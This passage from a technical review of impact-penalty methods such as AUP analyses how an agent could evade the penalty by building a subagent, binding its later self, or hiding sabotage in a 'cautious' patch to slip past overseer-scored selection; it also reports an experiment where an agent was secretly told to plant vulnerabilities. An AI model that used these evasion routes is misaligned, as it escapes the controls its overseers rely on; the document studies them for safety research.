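In Armstrong's extreme case, A is boxed up inside SA and never speaks. SA has promised to obey A's orders in certain circumstances that will never arise, which keeps A's measured abilities at the baseline. SA's own penalty is strictly smaller than A's and does not stop SA from amassing power. Armstrong describes this SA as A with fewer restrictions. An observer could equally say that A had built a second agent around itself or that A had altered its own body and locked its old controls away. A rule based on counting agents would treat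 the same machine differently depending on which description was used.

Turner described another version without a subagent, in which A uses a "delusion box" that holds its auxiliary values constant while it gains power. He thought this would defeat the penalties in both relative reachability and AUP.

### Paying to bind a later self

In July 2020 Armstrong restated the fault as a conflict between an agent and its later self. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to limit the choices it will have later. According to *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, the usual reason to avoid this is that the environment can extract reward from such an agent without giving it any advantage in return.

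The post uses its own gridworld, where A earns $R_0$ the first time it stands on a blue button and the auxiliary reward $R$ gives 1 the first time it stands on a red one. A starts seven moves from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes eight moves and comes within three squares of the red button halfway along. The other route takes 46 moves and takes A up to 30 squares away from the red button and then back. Under AUP with the stepwise baseline, A is penalized $\gamma^n - \gamma^{n+1}$ whenever it moves between $n$ and $n+1$ squares from the red button, in either direction.

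Armstrong then lets A block itself, as a free action, from moving south for a number of turns. Twelve turns are enough here. An A that wanted $R$ would have to go to the point on the route directly above the red button, wait for the block to end, and then move south three times. That takes 15 turns instead of seven, so A incurs a single penalty of $0.9^7 - 0.9^{15} = 0.272$ at $\gamma = 0.9$. For the rest of the trip, A's position makes no difference to how soon it could reach the red button, and it walks to the blue button without any further penalty. If the blue button pays 1 and the penalties are discounted in the same way as the reward, the plans compare as follows:

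| Plan | Reward | Penalty before weighting | Net at $\lambda = 1$ | Net at $\lambda = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct route | 0.430 | 0.320 | 0.110 | −0.050 |
| Long route | 0.008 | 0.233 | −0.226 | −0.342 |
| Block south, then direct route | 0.430 | 0.272 | 0.158 | 0.022 |

At $\lambda = 1$, A would give up as much as 0.048 for the block. At $\lambda = 1.5$, the penalty keeps an ordinary A from setting out, but an A that can block itself still does.

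Armstrong points out that this differs from most cases of inconsistency. A smoker might throw away his cigarettes because he expects to want one later. A has no interest in the red button and would never have gone south, and it gives up that option only because the formula counts it.

The post extends the argument to the starting-state and inaction baselines. Nothing else moves in this world, so both baselines compare A with an A that stays seven moves from the red button. The penalty at distance $d$ is therefore $\gamma^d - \gamma^7$ per turn, which adds up to 0.623 along the direct route, more than the reward at $\lambda = 1$. A can avoid the penalty by making sure it can never reach the red button in fewer than seven turns.

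A lock on southward movement that opens four turns after A asks it to would achieve this exactly. From anywhere on the direct route, an A that wanted $R$ would ask, walk to the point above the red button while it waited, and then go south three times. That always takes seven turns, so $V_R$ never changes, and A incurs no penalty under any of the three baselines for fitting the lock or for the walk.

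Turner agreed that the other baselines could produce the same behaviour. Whenever reaching its goal would also make A better at an auxiliary goal, A will pay a little to restrict its later abilities. He thought that solving this, without bringing back interference or offsetting, would bring researchers much closer to dealing with subagents. (He also corrected Armstrong's account of how inaction rollouts would rescale the penalties, but said that this left the conclusion intact.)

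He added that the incentive is sometimes good, because A might choose to gain power in a narrow, specialised form rather than in general. A factory robot that builds a machine that can only bend wire has restricted itself in a way its designers would welcome. Whether a restriction is harmless depends on why the designers chose the auxiliary reward. If they care about the red button itself, A is safer when it can't go south. But if they chose the button as a sign that A is near something dangerous, the lock removes the sign without moving A away from the danger. A restriction that passes power to SA is worse, because SA keeps the options that A gives up.

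### What the state leaves out

In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, posted on 9 July 2020, Armstrong considers two possible causes of the inconsistency: the stepwise baseline resets every turn, and measures such as AUP contain a maximum over A's possible policies. He concludes that the maximum is the cause.

Every penalty he considers is a function of the environment, the actual state, the baseline state and sometimes the set of actions open to A. If the function doesn't use the action set, the penalty is an ordinary reward that depends on states, and A gains nothing by removing actions from its own set. Under the stepwise baseline the penalty also depends on the previous state, but this is common for reward functions. AUP does use the action set, because $V_R$ is the best that A could do with the actions it has.

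Twenty billion questions contains no such maximum, so by this argument it gives A no motive to restrict itself, even under the stepwise baseline. Yet a subagent defeats that combination completely, so self-restriction can't explain every way SA evades a penalty. When the baseline includes the effects of whatever A has already set in motion, A can evade the penalty as well with a lit fuse as with a subagent, and Krakovna's diagnosis of delayed effects fits better. Self-restriction explains the evasions that remain after designers adopt the inaction baseline.

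Shah raised a puzzle about the argument. AUP gives A a reward that depends only on the current state, and an agent with such a reward is normally consistent over time. It values a state the same way whenever it gets there, so its present and later selves agree about what to do. According to Shah, A is inconsistent in the example because the model's state records where A is but not whether A can go south, although the penalty depends on both. If designers add a variable for the block, A becomes consistent again, but its reward then depends on whether it has restricted its own actions, which intuitively the designers don't want. A commenter on Armstrong's second post similarly asked whether there can be a free action, or an act like breaking one's own legs, that the model's list of actions doesn't include.

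Armstrong's second post reaches a similar position. One can leave "south" among A's actions and define a new state that is identical except that moving south has the same effect as doing nothing. A then no longer wants to bind its later self, but prefers to enter a state in which "south" doesn't work. The two descriptions are almost equivalent, and the robot behaves the same way under both. The formal result about consistency therefore doesn't protect designers, because A can satisfy it and still get past the red button by restricting itself.

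### Which repairs follow

Each diagnosis suggests a fix that doesn't cover the other case. If the fault lies in subagents, designers would add SA's abilities to the formula, but this wouldn't help when A blocks its own turning, because A has then built no subagent. If the fault lies in self-restriction, they could calculate A's abilities as though it still had all its original actions. A would then receive the usual penalty of 0.470 beside the red button even if it had blocked its own turning, but it would still receive no penalty if SA were there instead.

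| Repair, under the inaction baseline | An independent SA that gains power | An A that blocks its own turning |
|---|---|---|
| Add SA's abilities | Penalised, if designers can define a subagent | Not penalised |
| Calculate with A's original actions | Not penalised | Penalised, if designers can recognise the restriction |
| Remove the maximum over A's policies | Penalised only for changes in what the formula tracks | No motive to block itself |

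The second repair also needs a boundary between A and the world. A program that forbids turning is a restriction on A. A wall that A builds across the side passage has the same effect, but the designers would presumably treat it as part of the world. Armstrong's equivalence between fewer actions and different states suggests that no formal property separates the program from the wall.

Agent-reward AUP changes the reward being maximized but still takes a maximum over A's policies. If subagents evade the penalty by exploiting a poor choice of auxiliary rewards, Turner was right to replace those rewards with A's own. But if Armstrong's diagnosis is correct, this change can't be enough, because A can still restrict itself until all its actions are worth the same. Of these repairs, only removing the maximum, as twenty billion questions and the measures of human power do, takes away A's motive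 to restrict itself.

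## Whether an agent could and would build such a subagent

A motive to build SA is dangerous only if A can act on it. In Armstrong's gridworlds, the parts lie beside A and assembly takes a few turns. In other environments, A would have to gather materials, write SA's program and assemble the machine. The formula would compare each step with doing nothing.

### Having a subagent and building one

Armstrong separates three questions: how small the penalty for having a well-designed SA can be, how large the penalty is for each practical step of building it, and what restrictions SA faces once it is running. His one-action construction addresses the first question, and his results on baselines and on $f$ address the third.

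He describes the steps of building a subagent only through examples, such as the teleporter corridor. Beyond those, he argues that a superintelligent agent should be able to build one in most situations, because nobody has proved it impossible.

He concedes that this part is the most open to criticism, and the argument is weak. The lack of an impossibility proof doesn't show that a low-penalty way of building SA exists in a given world, and A's intelligence helps only if such a way exists.

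Avoiding the penalty is harder while A is building SA than once SA is finished, because a half-built robot doesn't react to anything. A finished SA can respond differently to each auxiliary reward A might pursue, so its program can correct A's abilities one at a time. During assembly, A's abilities depend on where A and the parts are, and all of these abilities must simultaneously match the values they would have after a noop.

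However, the steps may be cheap even when they aren't free. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove a limit on how much a reversible change can matter. Suppose A can get from state $s$ to state $s'$ and back with certainty, in at most $k$ turns each way. Then for any reward between 0 and 1 per turn,

$$\big|V_R(s) - V_R(s')\big| \le \frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}.$$

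From the worse state, A can reach the better one in $k$ turns, so it loses at most $k$ turns of reward. The largest possible value of $V_R$ is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the change is at most a fraction $1-\gamma^k$ of that.

If A could undo an assembly step in five turns, the step would change each auxiliary ability by at most 2% of its maximum at $\gamma = 0.996$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the limit is 41%, a much weaker guarantee. The limit applies to both losses and gains, but it doesn't cover the step that sets SA free, because A may be unable to reverse that step and has to rely on SA's program instead.

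### Doubts in the Alignment Newsletter

Flo, who summarised the argument for the Alignment Newsletter, doubted that SA could weaken A without a large penalty. Flo worried that a promise to balance out every change in A's abilities might severely restrict SA. Armstrong answered that SA needs no restriction after the first action, but this is true only under the stepwise baseline.

Flo also suggested that A's measured abilities might depend mostly on which subagents it could build. A robot that serves a single auxiliary reward may be easier to build than a general one. If A built the general one, it might lose much of its ability to achieve each auxiliary reward, and the penalty would rule the plan out. Armstrong answered that one subagent is enough, since it can build any others itself. Flo explained that the objection required only that building many subagents would be slow or infeasible,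 not that A would build several.

A small example shows when Flo is right. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for every turn that a robot bakes bread, A has parts for only one robot, and a simple baking robot takes five turns to build. With $\gamma = 0.9$, A's ability is $10 \times 0.9^5 = 5.90$. A general-purpose SA takes ten turns. The table gives A's ability after its first turn of work on SA, assuming that a finished SA could also bake:

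| What A can do with the parts | A's ability | Loss compared with a noop |
|---|---|---|
| Only finish SA, in nine more turns | 3.87 | 2.03 |
| Recover them in one turn and build the baking robot | 5.31 | 0.59 |
| Leave them, because it has a second set | 5.90 | 0 |

If A can't recover the parts, one turn of work reduces its ability to get bread baked by a third. With no scaling and $\lambda = 1$, the penalty for that turn is twice the reward for a task worth 1. SA's program can't prevent this, because SA doesn't exist yet. The objection is therefore strong where parts are scarce and assembly is hard to undo, and it disappears where parts are plentiful.

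### More auxiliary rewards

Designers might hope to make building a subagent harder by adding auxiliary rewards. If A is on an open floor and the only auxiliary reward is for reaching a red button, A can fetch the parts it needs without penalty by walking in a circle around the button, because its distance from the button never changes. If there is also a reward for reaching a green button somewhere else, every short step changes at least one of the two distances, so A can't fetch the parts without some penalty.

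But the penalty that extra auxiliary rewards can add for building SA need not be large. AUP averages over the auxiliary rewards, and at $\gamma = 0.996$ one step changes A's ability to reach any button by about 0.4%, however many buttons there are. Extra rewards raise the penalty more when some of them depend on things A has to use up, like the parts for the baking robot.

### What the experiments tested

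Turner and colleagues tested AUP in 2019 in five small gridworlds. In four, A earns 1 for reaching a goal square and should get there without wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling an off switch, or stopping a pallet moving towards someone. In the fifth, A earns 1 for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt and should not put it back.

Before each trial, the researchers drew 30 auxiliary rewards at random, and A learned their values over 6,000 practice episodes. Most of the agents then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. The "learned AUP" agent had no such model and compared its action with a noop for only one turn.

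| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| AUP, stepwise baseline with rollouts | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Learned AUP | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Failed |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
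| AUP, losses only | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Passed | Passed | Failed | Failed | Passed |

Only the full method passed every test. Five random rewards were enough, although none of them described the side effects. Turner and colleagues took this as a sign that abilities are correlated, so that an act that makes one goal harder to reach usually makes many others harder too.

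These worlds were tiny, so in 2020 Turner and colleagues moved to SafeLife, which is based on the Game of Life and has billions of possible states. A earns reward by building grey patterns or removing red cells, and any damage to green patterns counts as a side effect.

The researchers generated the single auxiliary reward automatically. A wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what A saw into one number, which became the reward. A then spent a million steps learning how well it could raise that number, and 3.9 million steps training on the task with the AUP penalty. The researchers compared A with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

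| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build grey patterns among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

In the three tasks without random yellow cells, a simple penalty on every changed cell limited side effects at least as well as AUP, but A usually earned less reward with it. When yellow cells appeared at random, A usually earned none with the simple penalty. AUP's advantage was that it let A make changes that A could undo, such as moving a crate. AUP's results varied with the randomly generated levels, and in a further set of runs on the first task it left just over half the side effects instead of 28%.

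None of this shows whether an AUP agent would build a subagent. In the 2019 worlds, A could only move in four directions or do nothing, and an episode lasted at most 20 steps. No sequence of moves could produce a second agent. In SafeLife, A could also create and destroy living cells next to itself, and the Game of Life can carry out any computation on an infinite grid. A clever enough player might therefore start a pattern that did the player's work elsewhere. But the grid was finite, the paper neither assumes nor models another agent, and the researchers measured only task reward, episode length and damage to green cells. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) had hoped that people would use the game for several agents at once, but the AUP tests had only one.

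The SafeLife settings would make a subagent's job easier. With a single auxiliary reward, SA has only one ability to balance. The one-turn comparison also misses most delayed effects, and Turner and colleagues warn that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values don't reflect. Adding more rewards isn't a simple fix, because AUP did worse with four or eight rewards than with one, which surprised them. When abilities are correlated, designers can catch ordinary accidents with a short list of rewards, but SA also has fewer separate quantities to keep steady.

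### Subagents that A can stop

Koen Holtman's *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) gives a reason to expect that A would keep control of whatever it builds. Holtman considers penalties that apply when an agent loses the ability to pursue other goals it might receive later. If resources are limited and the future is uncertain, he expects an agent facing such penalties to build only subagents that it can easily stop or redirect, because a machine that never stops would go on using materials that the agent might need for its next goal.

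Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, had already simulated a case of this. An agent runs a car factory and earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. At some point people press a button, and from then on each petrol car earns −2. Before that, the agent can build a second production line, run by a subagent that makes only petrol cars. It can choose a subagent that obeys a stop signal or one that doesn't, and both cost the same.

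Holtman computed the best behaviour for several agent designs. An agent made indifferent to the button was also indifferent between the two subagents, because it planned as if nobody would ever press the button. He then added a penalty of 10,000 whenever the agent's best attainable total under the later rewards fell below 5. With this penalty, the agent built only the stoppable subagent. An unstoppable line would have kept making ten petrol cars a turn, which score −20 under the later rewards, and the main line could earn at most 10 from electric cars, so the total would have fallen below 5.

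Here an agent could build a second agent, and it did so whenever that was to its advantage. But the simulator provided construction as a single ready-made action, so the result doesn't show how hard building one would be. The penalty also differed from AUP because it covered only losses, and Armstrong's analysis likewise predicts that a penalty on losses makes A keep command of SA. AUP also penalises gains, which favours an independent SA under the inaction baseline, so A's motives to keep command of SA and to make it independent would compete.

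Who can stop SA also matters. In Holtman's factory, people press the button, which changes the agent's reward and gives the agent an incentive to stop the second line. In Armstrong's extreme case, A keeps a command over SA that it never intends to use, so the command doesn't help the designers.

Holtman points out a gap in his method. If the subagent makes only petrol engines, the later reward doesn't count them, so the agent has no reason to make that subagent stoppable. A rule against unstoppable subagents would need definitions of "subagent" and "stopped" with few loopholes. In the later paper, he adds that building an unstoppable subagent can be a winning move against competitors. He describes the mathematics of controlling subagents as largely open.

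### Other scores and a penalty weight that adapts

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the scores that replace AUP's $Q$-values come from several overseers, which can be weaker AI models. Each gives a score $q_i(s,a)$ to every action the agent proposes. With $a_0$ for the cautious action that serves as the comparison, the penalty is

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|.$$

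The system takes the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda_t\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is the agent's own score for the action. It then observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, which measures the harm done, and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average loss that the designers will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. The weight rises after a harmful action and drifts down after harmless ones. If $\bar\lambda$ is a weight at which the system always chooses $a_0$, the main theorem says that the average loss over the first $n$ actions is at most

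$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n},$$

provided that the starting weight $\lambda_0$ isn't far above $\bar\lambda$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\bar\lambda = 2$, $\lambda_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the limit after 1,000 actions is 0.071. It holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

In the main experiment, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. The agent had a 50% chance of receiving a secret instruction to hide a vulnerability in its most thorough patch. The scores came from ten reviews by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. At a target of 5%, the system released a sabotaged patch in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the problems. Always releasing the most cautious patch solved 12.0%, while always releasing the most thorough one solved 29.0% but resulted in sabotage in 55.0% of cases.

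The paper also compares its method with ordinary AUP in a gridworld where the number of animals that A might harm changes with the seasons. At similar rates of harm (22.9% and 22.5%), A earned a total reward of 70 with the adaptive weight and 62 with a fixed weight. A could only move in four directions or stay put, so this test couldn't involve a subagent either.

The new scores could help against SA when A releases it. An overseer who reads SA's program doesn't need to calculate what A could do next, so programming SA to help A in some hypothetical future wouldn't cancel the penalty. The patches were programs that would run later, so the software test is a rough model of inspecting SA before its release. But the overseers still have to recognise the danger, and a 5% failure rate isn't very reassuring if A needs to release SA only once. The paper acknowledges that its method is poorly suited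 to very rare catastrophes.

The adaptive weight doesn't close the loophole, because the theorem assumes that every action except $a_0$ has a penalty above zero, which isn't true in Armstrong's construction. If releasing SA gets the same scores as $a_0$ and is better for the task, no weight will prevent it, and $\bar\lambda$ doesn't exist.

The theorem also assumes that $a_0$ never causes a loss. Once SA is running, A can take $a_0$ on every turn while SA does harm. The weight keeps falling if the designers don't count that harm. If they do count it, the weight rises without limit, but A is already taking the action that the weight is supposed to encourage. In the software test, the agent also wrote the cautious patch, which has a penalty of zero by definition. The researchers kept sabotage out of that patch, but an agent trying to evade the method would hide it there.

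### Whether a trained agent would look for the loophole

Armstrong's A plans to maximize its task reward minus the penalty. Turner once thought about AUP agents this way, but he later warned that trained systems need not work like this. Training makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever it did before a high reward. The resulting agent may have habits or goals that earned reward in training without caring about the reward itself.

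In SafeLife, the penalty affected A only through these adjustments. After training, the network chose its moves based on the grid and had no access to the penalty formula, so there was no obvious reason for it to search for a program that would bring the formula to zero. It could have learned to build SA by doing so in training and getting more reward. But if building SA took a specific sequence of ten actions and A chose each one at random from five options, it would succeed about once in ten million attempts. An agent that already knew how to build and program machines might succeed much sooner.

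Turner's reservation makes it less certain that A would build SA to evade the penalty, but it also makes the penalty a less reliable safeguard. Armstrong's inequality for penalties on losses still holds, but it protects people only if A tries to keep its penalty small. An agent that has learned some other goal may ignore the penalty. If a powerful subagent would serve that goal, the agent can build one without having to find a way around the penalty.

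The arguments about maximisers apply most directly to systems that compute the penalty when they act. The planning agents of 2019 did this, and so does the selection rule in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Under that rule, the model that proposes actions doesn't need any information about the penalty or a goal of evading it. If a proposal that releases a subagent has the highest task score, and the overseers rate it the same as the cautious action, the rule will select it.
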